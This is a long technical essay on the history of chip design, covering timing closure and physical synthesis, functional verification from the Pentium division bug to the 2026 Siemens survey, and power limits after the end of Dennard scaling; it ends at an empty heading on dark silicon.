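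If three gates in a row each drive four times their own input capacitance and the last one drives 64 units, their input capacitances are 16, 4 and 1 units, counting back from the last gate. If a longer wire at the end raises the load to 128 units, keeping the same ratio requires input capacitances of 32, 8 and 2 units. The path is as fast as before, but its gates are twice as large, and the register that feeds the first gate has to drive 2 units instead of 1.

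The method therefore turns uncertainty about delay into uncertainty about area and power. According to Kahng, it reduces iterations but requires guardbanding, which means designing with extra safety margins. Enlarging a gate also doesn't reduce the wire's own resistance, so long wires still need repeaters. To work properly, the method needs a library that offers cells in many strengths. According to Otten and colleagues, the strongest cells drive so much current that the wires heat up and can fail at the connections between layers. The router then has to use wider wires and additional connections.

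A placement tool can at least limit the growth in area. Sulimma, Neumann and colleagues showed that, with constant delays, minimizing circuit area amounts to minimizing a weighted sum of wire lengths, and the tool has to compute the weights only once. Their placement method reduced area by 15% on average and by 27% on some circuits. Their paper and the one by Otten and colleagues each have an author from Magma Design Automation, a tool vendor.

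### Physical synthesis

IBM's Placement-Driven Synthesis brought placement into synthesis. The program started with synthesis alone, then spread the logic over a coarse grid so that it could estimate the distances between gates while it could still restructure the logic. As the logic took its final form, the program divided the grid more finely, which improved its estimates of wire length. Darringer and colleagues also describe how IBM divided the work on large chips among several computers. Each computer loaded the whole design, picked a block with bad timing, repaired it while keeping the surrounding blocks fixed, and wrote the result back for the others to read.

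Alpert and colleagues set out a typical sequence from about a decade later:

1. The tool places the gates and analyzes the timing with the new wire lengths.
2. It looks for gates that drive too large a load and for signals that change too slowly, and corrects them by inserting buffers (repeaters) and resizing gates.
3. It shifts cells to remove overlaps, because the corrections may have added hundreds of thousands of buffers.
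4. It works on the slowest paths, checking the timing after each change.
5. Once it can no longer improve the slowest paths, it repairs the thousands of milder failures, so as to leave as little as possible to the designer.

Even then, "the design may still be far from closing". The designer then either repairs paths by hand or starts the sequence again with a better idea of which wires matter.

The buffers also constrained the router. The router can take an unbroken wire around a crowded region, but a wire with a buffer every millimeter must pass through each buffer. If the router takes a detour elsewhere, that path becomes slower than the tool predicted. In the early years of physical synthesis, engineers could leave routing until they had finished timing, but Alpert and colleagues report that this was no longer possible by the time they wrote.

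### Integrated tool suites

The next step was to combine the whole flow from RTL to final layout in one system, with synthesis, timing analysis, placement and routing working on the same data. Kahng expected such systems to run at the push of a button and individual tools to lose much of their value. Buyers of a combined system give up some choice.

Vendors took years to replace the wire-load model. Chakraborty and Olson's slides on the history of Synopsys's Design Compiler, in *Synthesis for Advanced Nodes* (2012), date wire-load models from 1986 and show them in use down to 90 nanometers (nm). Models that accounted for physical layout arrived at 130 to 90 nm, and at 65 nm and below the models also covered the capacitance between neighboring wires. Otten and colleagues had reported that wire delay was already overtaking gate delay in many designs below 250 nm. The lag fits Kahng's estimate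 that new methods needed up to five to seven years to go from publication to production, which left designers working on current problems with old tools.

Integration also showed that synthesis could cause problems that no layout tool could fix. Chakraborty and Olson list netlist structures that crowd the wiring however the cells are arranged, including aggressive sharing of logic. Berkeley's MIS program had cut the number of gates for Intel by sharing logic.

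Slides from Design Compiler's vendor claim that the tool's timing came within 5% of the timing after placement and routing, and that its guidance made placement run 1.5 times faster. Neither figure measures how much sooner a chip was finished. A decade earlier, Kahng had complained that the field had few ways to judge how a new tool affected the whole design process, and that published descriptions were often too thin for others to repeat or even compare the work. The published gains are mostly in area, running time and prediction accuracy, so it is hard to say how many rounds of iteration or weeks of schedule any of these remedies saved.

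### How serious was the problem?

In 1997 the Semiconductor Industry Association's technology roadmap included a graph showing gate delay falling and wire delay rising steeply. The graph became popular, and a number of papers predicted the end of conventional wiring. Sylvester and Keutzer disagreed in a 1998 conference paper, *Getting to the Bottom of Deep Submicron*, and a 1999 magazine article, *Rethinking deep-submicron circuit design*. They argued that wire delay need not grow if designers build a chip from modules, because the wires inside a module shrink along with it. They said existing methods should suffice for modules of up to 50,000 gates, and only the wires between larger pieces would need a new approach. The 1999 article lists their affiliation as Synopsys, which sold the synthesis tools in question.

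Ho and colleagues accept much of this argument but criticize the roadmap's graph because it uses the delay of a single transistor with nothing attached, about 5 ps at 0.18 µm, while a gate with a realistic load takes 90 ps. The graph also keeps wire length fixed, though most wires get shorter with each new process. The same objection applies to a graph in the paper by Otten and colleagues, which compares the delay of a wire fixed at 43 µm with the smallest gate delay.

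Ho and colleagues use the term "wire exceptions" for the long wires that synthesis gets wrong, and measure the work of repairing them in designer-days. Shrinking a block makes its exceptions only slightly worse, but the number of blocks on a chip grows exponentially. Suppose each block of 50,000 gates has ten exceptions and each takes two days to repair. A chip of one million gates then needs 400 designer-days. A chip of 40 million gates, the size that IBM's tools could handle in 2000, needs 16,000 days, or about 64 engineers for a year. The ten exceptions and the two days are invented, but the work would grow in proportion to the number of blocks whatever their values.

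Wires between blocks limited clock speed less than the roadmap suggested. Designers of fast processors put registers along these wires so that a signal could take several cycles to cross. The Alpha 21264 processor, for example, divides its integer unit into two clusters and takes an extra cycle to send a result from one to the other. The clock stays fast, but the program loses a little time whenever it uses that connection.

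Sylvester and Keutzer were probably right about the delay inside a block. But the schedule of a large project depends more on the number of repairs, which the 50,000-gate rule reduces only if the tools produce fewer exceptions in each block. Small blocks also shift work to dividing the RTL sensibly, giving each block a share of the clock period and planning the wires between blocks.

### What moved the limit

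Shrinking features made long wires slower relative to gates, and no improvement in software could change that. Within blocks, however, Ho and colleagues note that the existing tools would have been good enough if designers had moved their old chips unchanged to each new process. Designers instead used the extra space to add logic, which increased the number of problem wires, so in Gustafson's terms the slow part of the work grew with the size of the job.

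The order in which the tools worked made this worse. Wire-load models made sense when wires were short and gates were slow, but vendors kept synthesis before layout after those conditions had changed. Teams designing the fastest chips had to depart from this sequence early, planning the positions of the large blocks at the start and sizing the circuits to suit. Ho and colleagues write that teams with less demanding targets could ignore wires for longer.

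Faster synthesis probably exposed the problem of slow wires sooner. Chakraborty and Olson credit Design Compiler with cutting gate-level design from days to hours or minutes, after which rounds of layout and repair took a larger share of the design time. But synthesis did not create the slow wires. A team that drew its schematics by hand would have met them on the same large chip, and would have taken longer to redraw the gates after each failed layout.

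### Timing closure in 2025 and 2026

Timing closure is still iterative. The 2025 VeriLoC project attributes repeated placement and routing to much the same cause as Otten and colleagues did. In 2026, Wang described an instability that IBM's engineers had already encountered in the 1990s.

The 2025 survey by Wu and colleagues describes two groups of remedies, prediction and merging. Wire-load models are a precedent for the first, and physical synthesis for the second. Predictions now start earlier. Wire-load models estimated the result of placement during synthesis, whereas VeriLoC makes its predictions before synthesis has produced any gates.

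The number of targets a design must meet at once has also grown. Alpert and colleagues already used the term "design closure" for meeting timing, routability, area, yield and power targets together. A tool can speed up a slow path by using transistors that switch at a lower voltage, but these leak more current, so fixing the timing may put the design over its power budget.

Timing closure probably takes less work today than functional verification, judging by Siemens EDA's 2026 survey. It can still delay a tapeout, because the last failing paths appear only when the layout is nearly finished and engineers have the least freedom to change it.

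## Functional verification from the Pentium division bug to the 2026 industry survey

A static timing tool can check every path on a chip because a path's delay hardly depends on the data the chip is processing. Whether the chip computes the right result does depend on the data, and often on what the chip did thousands of cycles earlier. Verification engineers can therefore try only a tiny share of the possible cases, and much of their work is choosing which ones.

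### Why checking grows faster than designing

Two 32-bit operands have 2^64 combinations, about 1.8 × 10^19. A machine that checked a billion every second would need about 585 years to test one 32-bit adder exhaustively. To widen the adder to 64 bits, the designer only has to change a number in the RTL, but testing it exhaustively would take 2^64 times as long.

Storage makes the problem worse because a circuit with n one-bit registers has up to 2^n states and may respond to the same input differently in each. A small control block with 100 such registers has up to 1.3 × 10^30 states.

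These numbers overstate the work, since nobody tests an adder exhaustively. A simple adder repeats one small circuit for each bit. That circuit has three inputs (two operand bits and a carry), so eight tests cover its behavior, and an engineer can reason from one bit to the next. This method doesn't work for control logic, which has no repeating structure. Many of its states can never occur, but finding out which ones also takes work.

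Blocks that are each correct can still fail together. In a hypothetical example, the specification says that the address a processor sends to memory must be "valid with the request". The processor's designer holds the address for one cycle, but the memory's designer assumes that it stays until the memory answers. Each block passes its own tests because its tests and its design follow the same reading of the specification. On the finished chip, the memory reads wrong addresses whenever it is busy.

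The number of places for such misunderstandings grows faster than the number of blocks. Ten blocks form 45 pairs. Advanced SoCs often contain around 150 reused blocks, according to Foster's *Trends in Functional Verification*, which presents a 2016 industry survey, and 150 blocks form 11,175 pairs. Most pairs never exchange signals directly, but the two blocks may still compete for the same memory, or one may be switched off to save power when the other needs it.

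In 91% of the designs in that survey, blocks also ran on separate clocks with no fixed relation to each other. If a register samples a signal from another clock just as the signal changes, the register can hover between 0 and 1 before it settles. Simulating the RTL cannot show this fault, because signals in RTL switch cleanly. Engineers can simulate the gates with their delays, but usually only late in the project. Static tools check the RTL for signals that cross between clocks without protection.

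### The Pentium division bug

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, noticed that his Pentium computer got some divisions wrong. The best-known example is 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727. The answer is 1.33382 to five decimal places, and the Pentium returned 1.33374.

The Pentium calculated quotients two bits at a time. At each step, it used the leading bits of the divisor and current remainder to look up the next digit, from −2 to 2, in a table built into the chip. Five cells that should have held a 2 held a 0. Most divisions never used those cells, but when one did, the digit was too small and later steps could not correct the error. Intel blamed a script that had copied the table into the hardware, but when Shirriff examined the chip's silicon in 2024, he traced the wrong entries to a mathematical mistake in defining the table.

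Intel estimated that the fault would affect about one in nine billion divisions of random numbers. A simulation running 100 divisions a second would take almost three years, on average, to reach an affected division. Intel first offered new chips only to customers who could show they needed the accuracy. In December 1994, after IBM had stopped shipping computers with the Pentium, Intel agreed to replace any affected chip on request, and it took a charge of $475 million.

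Intel then set out to prove that its floating-point circuits and their microcode (the built-in programs that carry out complex instructions) were correct. According to Gelsinger and colleagues, this led to new work with university researchers and to the founding of Intel's Strategic CAD Labs. They admit that formal verification fell short of its promise. It lasted in the design flow as equivalence checking, the kind of comparison with the RTL that Singer had automated for the Pentium's datapath. Intel wrote a program called SALT for the logic between registers and another called PEPPER for circuits that include registers.

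Equivalence checking would have caught an error that a script introduced when copying the table from the RTL to the gates, but not an error already in the RTL.

### What the methods check and what they miss

An arbiter is a circuit that might, for example, let four blocks share one memory by granting access to one at a time. An engineer who writes tests for it by hand will test only the situations they think of.

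In constrained-random simulation, a program generates random inputs within rules that the engineer sets. For the arbiter, a rule might be that no block withdraws a request before it gets an answer. If the rules are too strict, the program never generates some legal cases. The testbench also needs a model that predicts the correct outputs, and an error in that model can hide an error in the design.

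Rare coincidences are harder to reach in simulation. Suppose each of the four blocks requests the memory in 10% of cycles, independently of the others. All four then request it together once in 10,000 cycles. If the memory refreshes once every 1,000 cycles, the four requests coincide with a refresh once in ten million cycles. A simulator running 1,000 cycles a second takes about three hours to reach that case. If the fault also needs an error signal that arrives once in 1,000 cycles, the simulator takes almost four months. Engineers can shorten this time by making rare events more frequent, provided they suspect which events matter.

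Coverage measures what the tests have exercised. Code coverage records which lines of the RTL have run. Functional coverage records whether listed situations have occurred, such as four simultaneous requests during a refresh. Both help a team find gaps in its tests. But a line can run and produce a wrong result that no test checks, and the list holds only situations someone thought of. If the list had included every reachable cell in the Pentium's table, covering it would have required divisions that used the five faulty cells.

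An assertion is a rule an engineer writes into the design or testbench, for example that the arbiter never grants two requests at once. If the rule fails during simulation, the tool stops at that cycle, often long before the error would reach an output, so the engineer has less to trace back. An assertion catches an error only if the tests create a situation that breaks the rule. Gelsinger and colleagues found formally written properties helpful mainly as checks during simulation.

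Formal property checking takes the same rules and tries to prove that no sequence of inputs can break them. For a small arbiter it can do so completely, without any tests. Larger circuits have too many states for the tool to cover, and it may show only that no violation occurs within, say, 50 cycles of a reset. The proof also depends on assumptions about the inputs, and a false assumption can exclude the case that fails. The rules may be incomplete. For example, a rule against granting two requests at once does not catch an arbiter that never grants any.

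The method used to require specialists. Vendors have since packaged it as automatic checks for particular faults, such as blocks that wait for each other forever. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* reports that 35% of designs in the 2022 survey used formal property checking and 32% used the automatic checks.

An emulator is a machine built from programmable hardware that takes on the logic of the design. It runs far faster than a software simulator, fast enough to start an operating system before the chip is made. Foster explains in *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study* that the need for emulators grew when ordinary processors stopped getting much faster, because simulators had relied on faster processors to speed up. Engineers can also build a prototype from FPGAs, but a design of more than 80 million gates has to be split across several of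 them, which is a major engineering job. Emulators and prototypes still run one sequence of events at a time, and they do not reproduce the delays or the electrical behavior of the final silicon.

Foster notes that constrained-random simulation, functional coverage and general formal checking work well on blocks and subsystems but scale poorly to a whole SoC. Teams therefore depend most on emulation and prototypes at the SoC level, where the blocks are first combined. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes products that fail even though every block is correct, coverage is complete, the formal proofs pass and the software starts in emulation. The failures come from interactions between parts that different teams checked separately, such as firmware and power management.

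None of these methods helps much when the specification is wrong. Foster's surveys list changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications among the causes of functional flaws, though design errors are a more common cause.

### How the surveys work

Most figures on verification come from a survey funded by Foster's employer, which was Mentor Graphics until Siemens bought it. The questionnaire follows two North American studies that Collett International Research ran in 2002 and 2004, and Foster kept the original wording where possible. The 2004 study had 201 participants, while the 2016 survey had 1,738 from around the world.

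For the 2016 survey, Wilson Research Group sent the invitations and withheld the participants' identities from Mentor. It drew names from eight lists, and Mentor excluded its own customers. Single-use codes prevented repeat responses, and analysts discarded inconsistent answers, such as ticking "a" throughout. Foster gave a margin of error of ±2.36 percentage points, which covers random sampling error but not bias in who chooses to answer. In 2010, most participants had come from a single list and worked on unusually advanced projects, and Foster later left most of that year's results out of his trends.

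The survey sample was not fully independent of the sponsor. According to Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, the lists used from 2007 to 2022 included members of the Verification Academy, a training site that Siemens runs. Since 2024 a commercial provider has supplied participants, who must first show relevant experience. Siemens warns that results from before and after this change do not measure exactly the same population. The newer samples seem to include more people responsible for whole systems.

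Siemens' documents disagree about the 2024 survey sample. The *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* says the sample came from acquired industry lists, as in earlier years. Many participants also skipped some questions in 2024. In 2026, the share who skipped a question was at most 5% for most questions and about 10% for the most-skipped ones.

The 2026 survey had 604 participants. Of these, 320 worked on integrated circuits or application-specific integrated circuits (IC/ASIC), whose design is fixed when they are manufactured, and 284 worked on FPGAs.

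### First-silicon success falls to 5%

| Survey | All participants | IC/ASIC projects with first-silicon success | Projects behind schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,738 | 33% | 69% |
| 2020 | 1,492 | 32% | 68% |
| 2022 | 980 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 597 | 14.4% | 75% |
| 2026 | 604 | 5% | Most |

For two decades, about 30% of projects could put their first silicon into production, according to Siemens' *Part 12*. The share then fell in three successive surveys, from 32% to 24%, then to 14.4%, and then to 5%. The fall from 24% to 14.4% coincided with the change in recruitment, so part of it may come from surveying different people. For each of the other two falls, respondents were recruited in the same way in both surveys.

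If all 320 IC/ASIC participants answered the question, 5% is 16 projects, with a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. The latest fall is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. A change in the mix of projects is a more plausible explanation. Siemens EDA reports particularly strong participation from teams that design processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators, and more of them took part than before. These chips are among the most complicated, so reported respins may be more common in a sample with more of them, even if no individual company has got worse.

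First-silicon success has also become a less clear measure. *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, a Semiconductor Engineering article on the 2024 results, reports that some large companies design chips only for their own data centers and budget for respins from the start. In the article, a Synopsys executive said some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. A company might consider respins worthwhile if learning from early silicon gets its chip to market sooner, but the survey would still count the chip as a failure.

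In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, which announced the results, Foster considers a shortage of engineers, poor methods, schedule pressure, larger designs and too little automation, but writes that the data do not support a single cause. He thinks "complexity itself has changed", because chips now combine many processors, software, and safety and security features whose interactions did not previously need checking. But he adds that the study does not show that any one of these lowers first-silicon success.

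Others have suggested causes that have little to do with complexity. Matt Graham of Cadence, another tool vendor, told Semiconductor Engineering that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring to match. In *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg*, from the same publication, Brian Bailey blamed the rush to respond to AI. When a reader objected, he conceded that the survey identifies no cause and that companies may simply have been cutting costs.

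Siemens sells verification software and has used the falling figures to promote it. Foster presented them as the reason the company invests in its Questa One product. Siemens therefore has an incentive to report low figures, though it had the same incentive when the figure stayed near 30%.

### Which flaws and which chips

Logic and functional flaws have remained the most common reason for a respin. They contributed to about half of the failures in 2022, according to a report on a talk by Foster on the chip-industry site SemiWiki. Flaws in tuning analog circuits, which handle continuous voltages instead of zeros and ones, jumped to 41% in 2020 and stayed high two years later. Projects can report several flaws, so the percentages add up to more than 100. By 2024 the share of functional errors was stable or falling, while problems with yield, reliability, safety and security were rising, Clarke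 reports in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design*.

Siemens' *Conclusion*, a comment on the 2016 survey, reports that smaller designs were less likely to achieve first-silicon success. The 2014 survey found the same, so size alone did not determine how hard a chip was to check. Projects that used more of the methods described above succeeded more often, and small projects tend to use fewer of them. Analog parts may add to the difficulty, since in 2022 nearly half of the designs with fewer than a million gates needed a respin because of analog problems.

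Neither result shows that better methods caused the success. A large company with an experienced team may both buy more tools and make fewer mistakes. The same survey found that projects following a formal safety standard did no better on respins than others, although such a standard prescribes a strict development process. The safety features are complicated and add to what the team has to check.

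Serious bugs are also common in FPGA projects. An FPGA needs no new manufacturing run after a mistake, so the survey measures how often serious bugs reached the finished product instead of counting respins. This happened in 78% of projects in 2016 and 83% in 2020.

### Engineers, project time and debugging

| Survey | Design engineers | Verification engineers | Project time spent in verification |
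|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 46% |
| 2012 | 8.5 | 8.4 | 56% |
| 2016 | 10.5 | 11.6 | 55% |
| 2020 | 10.3 | 11.4 | 56% |

The table gives averages for IC/ASIC projects, with staff counted at their peak. The number of verification engineers per designer rose from 0.6 in 2007 to 1.1 in 2016, mostly in the first five years. In 2022 the ratio was still about one to one, but five to one was not unusual in processor projects, according to Siemens. Foster said in his talk that he was starting to see similar ratios in chips for cars, which surprised him.

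Verification's share of project time has barely changed since 2012, although designs kept growing. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Weather Report*, on the 2018 survey, calls this remarkable. In 2026 the share was still roughly half. Better methods and more people evidently kept pace with the growth, at least in terms of time. Projects ran late about as often in 2020 as in 2007, so the causes of delay predate the recent fall in first-silicon success.

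Larger designs have many more engineers, but the ratio of verification engineers to designers hardly changes with size. Foster (2020), in the slides for *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study*, gives 5.1 designers and 4.7 verification engineers for designs under one million gates, and 16.3 designers and 17.6 verification engineers for designs above 80 million gates. The ratio rises only from 0.9 to 1.1 verification engineers per designer, although the larger designs have more than 80 times as many gates. The average ratio changed much more between 2007 and 2012, so larger chips alone probably did not cause that change. Teams may have been catching up with problems they had previously left to designers or luck, and they had more kinds of behavior to check.

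Verification engineers spend more time on debugging than on anything else. According to the survey, it took 39% of their time in 2016, 44% in 2018, 41% in 2020 and 47% in 2022. In 2016 they spent another 22% on building testbenches, 22% on creating and running tests and 14% on planning. Debugging is also the hardest part to schedule, because no one knows in advance how long a fault will take to trace. By Amdahl's formula, if debugging takes 47% of engineers' time, a tool that made it instantaneous would speed up their work by a factor of 1.9 at most. Most participants in the 2026 survey already used AI somewhere in verification, and debugging was one of its leading uses.

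SemiWiki suggests reducing bugs by describing hardware in higher-level languages, which need fewer lines of code. By a common but rough rule of thumb, 1,000 lines of new code contain 15 to 50 bugs in any language, so a description of the same hardware in 100 lines should contain two to five. Engineers must still check that the translation into RTL is correct. About 30% of ASIC projects used higher-level languages, according to the 2022 survey.

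### The claim that verification takes 70% of the effort

Siemens' *Part 3* explains that Foster's surveys avoid asking directly about verification effort because participants would be inclined to repeat the common 70% figure, for which he knew of no reliable source. SemiWiki's article on the 2022 survey says that verification has taken about 70% of project time since 2008, but Siemens' averages for 2012 to 2020 are between 53% and 57%.

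Including the time designers spend on verification gives a figure closer to 70%. In 2020 designers spent 47% of their time on it, which makes 10.3 designers equivalent to 4.8 full-time verifiers. Adding the 11.4 verification engineers gives 16.2 out of 21.7 people, or 75%. The same calculation gives 67% for 2007, when designers spent 46% of their time on verification.

These percentages cover only the two groups in the survey and assume that both stay at their peak size for equally long. Verification's share falls if engineers who lay out the chip or write its software are included. So 70% is a fair estimate for the people who write and check the RTL, but the surveys contradict it as a share of project time and do not establish it for the project as a whole.

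### Growth, new requirements and faster design tools

Faster design tools made verification more prominent. Foster credited automation and the reuse of existing blocks for keeping growth in the number of designers small between 2007 and 2010, while designs grew. But Intel and IBM had struggled with verification before they had synthesis, and verification's share of project time stayed flat after 2012 while design tools kept improving. Design automation can explain why verification became a larger share of the work, but not why the number of verification engineers per project more than doubled between 2007 and 2020.

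The most likely explanation for that increase is that there was more to verify. Larger chips needed larger teams, and each added block brought connections to check. New requirements arrived at the same time, so their effect is hard to separate from that of chip size. In 2004 Collett found embedded processors in 52% of North American designs. The worldwide figure was 74% in 2022, and by 2026 embedded processors were nearly universal. Over half of IC/ASIC projects in 2020 included security features that engineers had to verify, and 42% followed a safety standard.

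The fall in first-silicon success since 2020 seems to result more from new requirements than from design size. Small designs had been failing more often than large ones, and the flaws that became more common by 2024 concerned yield, reliability, safety and security. Foster similarly interprets the 2026 results as a sign that the scope of what needs checking may have grown faster than the usual definition of verification. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for growth, because it relies on participants' own accounts of their respins and on samples whose mix of projects has changed.

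## Power: a limit set by physics

For about two decades after the industry moved to CMOS, designers could rely on manufacturing advances for much of their power savings, because each generation of smaller transistors needed less power to switch. That stopped in the mid-2000s. Power management then became a task at every stage of design and something new for verification engineers to check.

### Dennard scaling

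A chip's dynamic power, the power it uses to switch its gates, is

P = α C V² f

Here α is the activity (the share of the chip's capacitance that switches in an average clock cycle), C is the total capacitance, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. Lowering the supply voltage from 1.2 V to 0.9 V, with everything else unchanged, cuts dynamic power to (0.9/1.2)² ≈ 56% of its original value.

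In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the effects of shrinking a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor. If both fall to 0.7 of their old values, the capacitance also falls to 0.7 and the transistor switches about 1.4 times as fast. Its power becomes 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. Its area also halves, so a chip of the same size can hold twice as many transistors, run them 1.4 times as fast and use no more power. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

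Chipmakers never followed the rule exactly. In each generation, processor voltages had fallen only to 0.85 times their previous value while clock frequencies had doubled, according to *System Drivers* (2001), part of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the industry's joint forecast and the successor to the 1997 roadmap. Power on a chip of fixed size therefore roughly doubled each generation (2 × 0.7 × 0.85² × 2). The high voltages and the fast clocks contributed about equally to this growth. Faster transistors accounted for only a factor of 1.4 in clock frequency, and designers gained the other 1.4 by putting fewer gates between registers.

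### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor switches on when its gate voltage passes a threshold. Flautner, Hu and colleagues, in an overview of leakage, relate a circuit's speed to the difference between supply voltage and threshold. Lowering the supply voltage without lowering the threshold slows the circuit.

Lowering the threshold voltage makes a transistor leak more when it is off, because more electrons have enough thermal energy to get through. How many get through depends on the threshold relative to the thermal voltage kT/q, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and q the charge of an electron. At room temperature kT/q is about 0.026 V, and it doesn't shrink with the transistor (Taur, 2002). As a rule of thumb, leakage grows tenfold for every 0.1 V reduction in the threshold.

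In this invented example, a chip running at 1.2 V uses 50 W for switching and loses 1 W to leakage. The clock frequency is the same in every row.

| Supply (V) | Threshold (V) | Difference (V) | Dynamic power (W) | Leakage (W) | Total (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 50 | 1 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 28 | 0.75 | 29 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 28 | 7.5 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 28 | 75 | 103 |

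The second row uses the least power, but its transistors may be too slow for the clock. A threshold of 0.2 V recovers some speed and still saves power. At 0.1 V, leakage alone exceeds the power of the original chip.

Electrons also leaked through the insulator under the gate, which by then was only a few atomic layers thick. Flautner and colleagues expected better insulating materials to bring this under control by 2010. Manufacturers did switch to hafnium-based materials, which allow a thicker layer but do not reduce the thermal leakage. The blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (The Shape of Code, 2026) dates both this switch and the end of Dennard scaling to 2007.

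In 2001, ITRS forecast that the fastest processors would run at 0.4 V by 2016, with a threshold voltage of 0.003 V. The leading manufacturing processes of 2016 ran at roughly 0.8 V, which takes about four times as much dynamic power as 0.4 V at the same capacitance, activity and clock frequency.

### Intel cancels Tejas

On May 7, 2004, Semiconductor Digest (2004) reported that Intel had dropped Tejas, the planned successor to its then-current Pentium 4, and Jayhawk, a related server processor. Tejas had been due in 2005, according to *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon* (Burt, 2004). Intel's spokesperson described the decision as a shift in priorities to speed up work on dual-core chips. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* put the gain at 12 to 18 months and suggested that Intel was having trouble with power and with making high-frequency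 processors on its new 90 nm process.

Intel's president, Paul Otellini, soon confirmed that Intel had changed direction because of heat. "You just can't ship desktop processors at 150 W," he said, according to CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*. The same article reports that Tejas would have drawn about 100 W, an unconfirmed figure on which Intel did not comment. Otellini's 150 W described where Intel's designs were heading, and neither figure was a measurement of Tejas.

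Later that year Intel also gave up on a 4 GHz Pentium 4, and its chief executive, Craig Barrett, apologized at a conference. "It was not that we couldn't get there," a marketing manager said in Tom's Hardware's *Larger cache to keep Pentium 4 competitive until arrival of dual-cores*, citing the tradeoff between performance and power. eWeek had noted in May that IBM and Sun had already moved to two cores.

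ITRS had explained in 2001 that two cores at half the frequency and half the voltage can do the same work as one core with a quarter of the dynamic power. Leakage limits how far the voltage can be lowered, so the saving is smaller. At 0.9 V instead of 1.2 V, the two slower cores together use 56% of the original dynamic power. They match the single core's speed only if the program divides evenly between them, which was Amdahl's objection. If 20% of the work has to run in sequence, the program takes 1.2 times as long.

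Chip area and design effort also favored using several cores. ITRS noted that each new core design took two to three times the area of the last one, on the same process, for 1.4 to 1.6 times the performance. Copying a finished core also let a team reuse the core's logic and much of its verification.

### Saving power in the design

Clock gating saves dynamic power by stopping the clock to registers whose contents aren't changing, though the gated circuits still leak current. The saving can be large, because the clock network can account for over 40% of a chip's dynamic power, according to ITRS's *Design* (2001). Synthesis tools can insert the gating automatically where the RTL shows that a register keeps its value.

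Power gating removes most of the leakage by disconnecting an idle block from its supply. The block then loses its stored data, so designers have to provide a way to save whatever it will need when power returns. They also add isolation cells, which hold the block's outputs at fixed values so that the rest of the chip does not read meaningless signals.

Designers can divide a chip into voltage domains, so a slow block can run at a lower voltage than a fast one. Signals between domains pass through level shifters, which convert one voltage into the other. In many chips, software also lowers a domain's voltage and frequency when the workload is light. Inside a block, tools can use leaky low-threshold transistors on the slowest paths and high-threshold ones elsewhere. ITRS estimated that mixing thresholds and supplies within a core could cut its power about fivefold.

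RTL cannot express that a block has lost power, so engineers describe the power domains, switches, isolation rules and permitted states in a separate power intent file. Two formats competed, the Common Power Format (CPF) and the Unified Power Format (UPF), and Semiconductor Engineering reports that some projects in 2020 used both. UPF is now IEEE Standard 1801. A simulator that reads the UPF file along with the RTL can replace the outputs of an unpowered block with unknown values, which exposes a missing isolation cell. Synthesis uses the same file to insert the cells.

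### More work for the other stages

Ten separately switched domains have 1,024 on/off combinations. Designers permit only some of these, but even 12 can have 132 transitions between them. A single transition takes several steps. To shut a block down, the chip might stop its clock, isolate its outputs, save its registers and then open the switch. If it opens the switch before saving the registers, the block powers up again with the wrong data. Software often starts these steps. The 2020 survey found that many projects had moved to software-controlled schemes since 2012, and checking these schemes completely often requires emulation.

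Every voltage mode also needs its own timing checks, because lowering the voltage slows gates but hardly changes wire delay. In a hypothetical block, one path has 700 ps of gate delay and 300 ps of wire delay, and another has 900 ps of gate delay and 50 ps of wire delay. The first is slower, at 1,000 ps against 950 ps. If a lower voltage makes the gates 1.5 times slower, the first path takes 1,350 ps and the second 1,400 ps. An engineer who had repaired only the first path would miss the one that limits the low-power mode. If a path crosses between two domains that can each run at three voltages, engineers must check it in up to nine voltage combinations, and repeat those checks for different temperatures and manufacturing variations.

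Layout engineers have to deliver more current as the supply voltage falls. A 100 W chip draws 83 amperes at 1.2 V and 111 at 0.9 V. With the same supply wires, the voltage lost on the way to the gates rises by a third. As a fraction of the supply voltage, the loss is 1.8 times as large. Engineers therefore have to plan the power grid early, when they know least about which blocks will be busy.

### The roadmap's targets for 2016

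In 2001 the ITRS set targets for how much power designers would have to save beyond the savings from smaller transistors. The targets were based on the projected needs of a hypothetical chip for a handheld organizer.

| Saving needed | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic power | 0 | 1.5× | 2.5× | 4× | 7× | 20× |
| Standby power | 2× | 6× | 15× | 30× | 150× | 800× |

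ITRS held the chip's power budget at 0.1 W in use and 2.1 mW on standby through 2016, while the chip's processor logic quadrupled with each generation. At 0.1 W, a 140-gram battery would last a week of continuous use.

The 800× target assumes transistors that save power in operation but leak heavily. With low-leakage transistors, the same model chip exceeded its standby power budget in 2016 by only 24%. But those transistors needed a higher supply voltage, and the chip used 15 times its total power budget. ITRS expected real chips to mix transistor types, so design techniques alone did not have to provide an 800-fold saving.

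Nobody built this chip, so it is hard to say how much of the saving the industry achieved. Later forecasts suggest the problem persisted. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers* (2014) calculated that the power challenge had become 20% harder than the 2011 roadmap predicted. ITRS's *System Integration* (2015) still listed power management among the challenges of the next five years. Phone makers also relaxed the requirement. A smartphone's processor can draw a few watts, and owners charge their phones every day.

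### Dark silicon and AI accelerators

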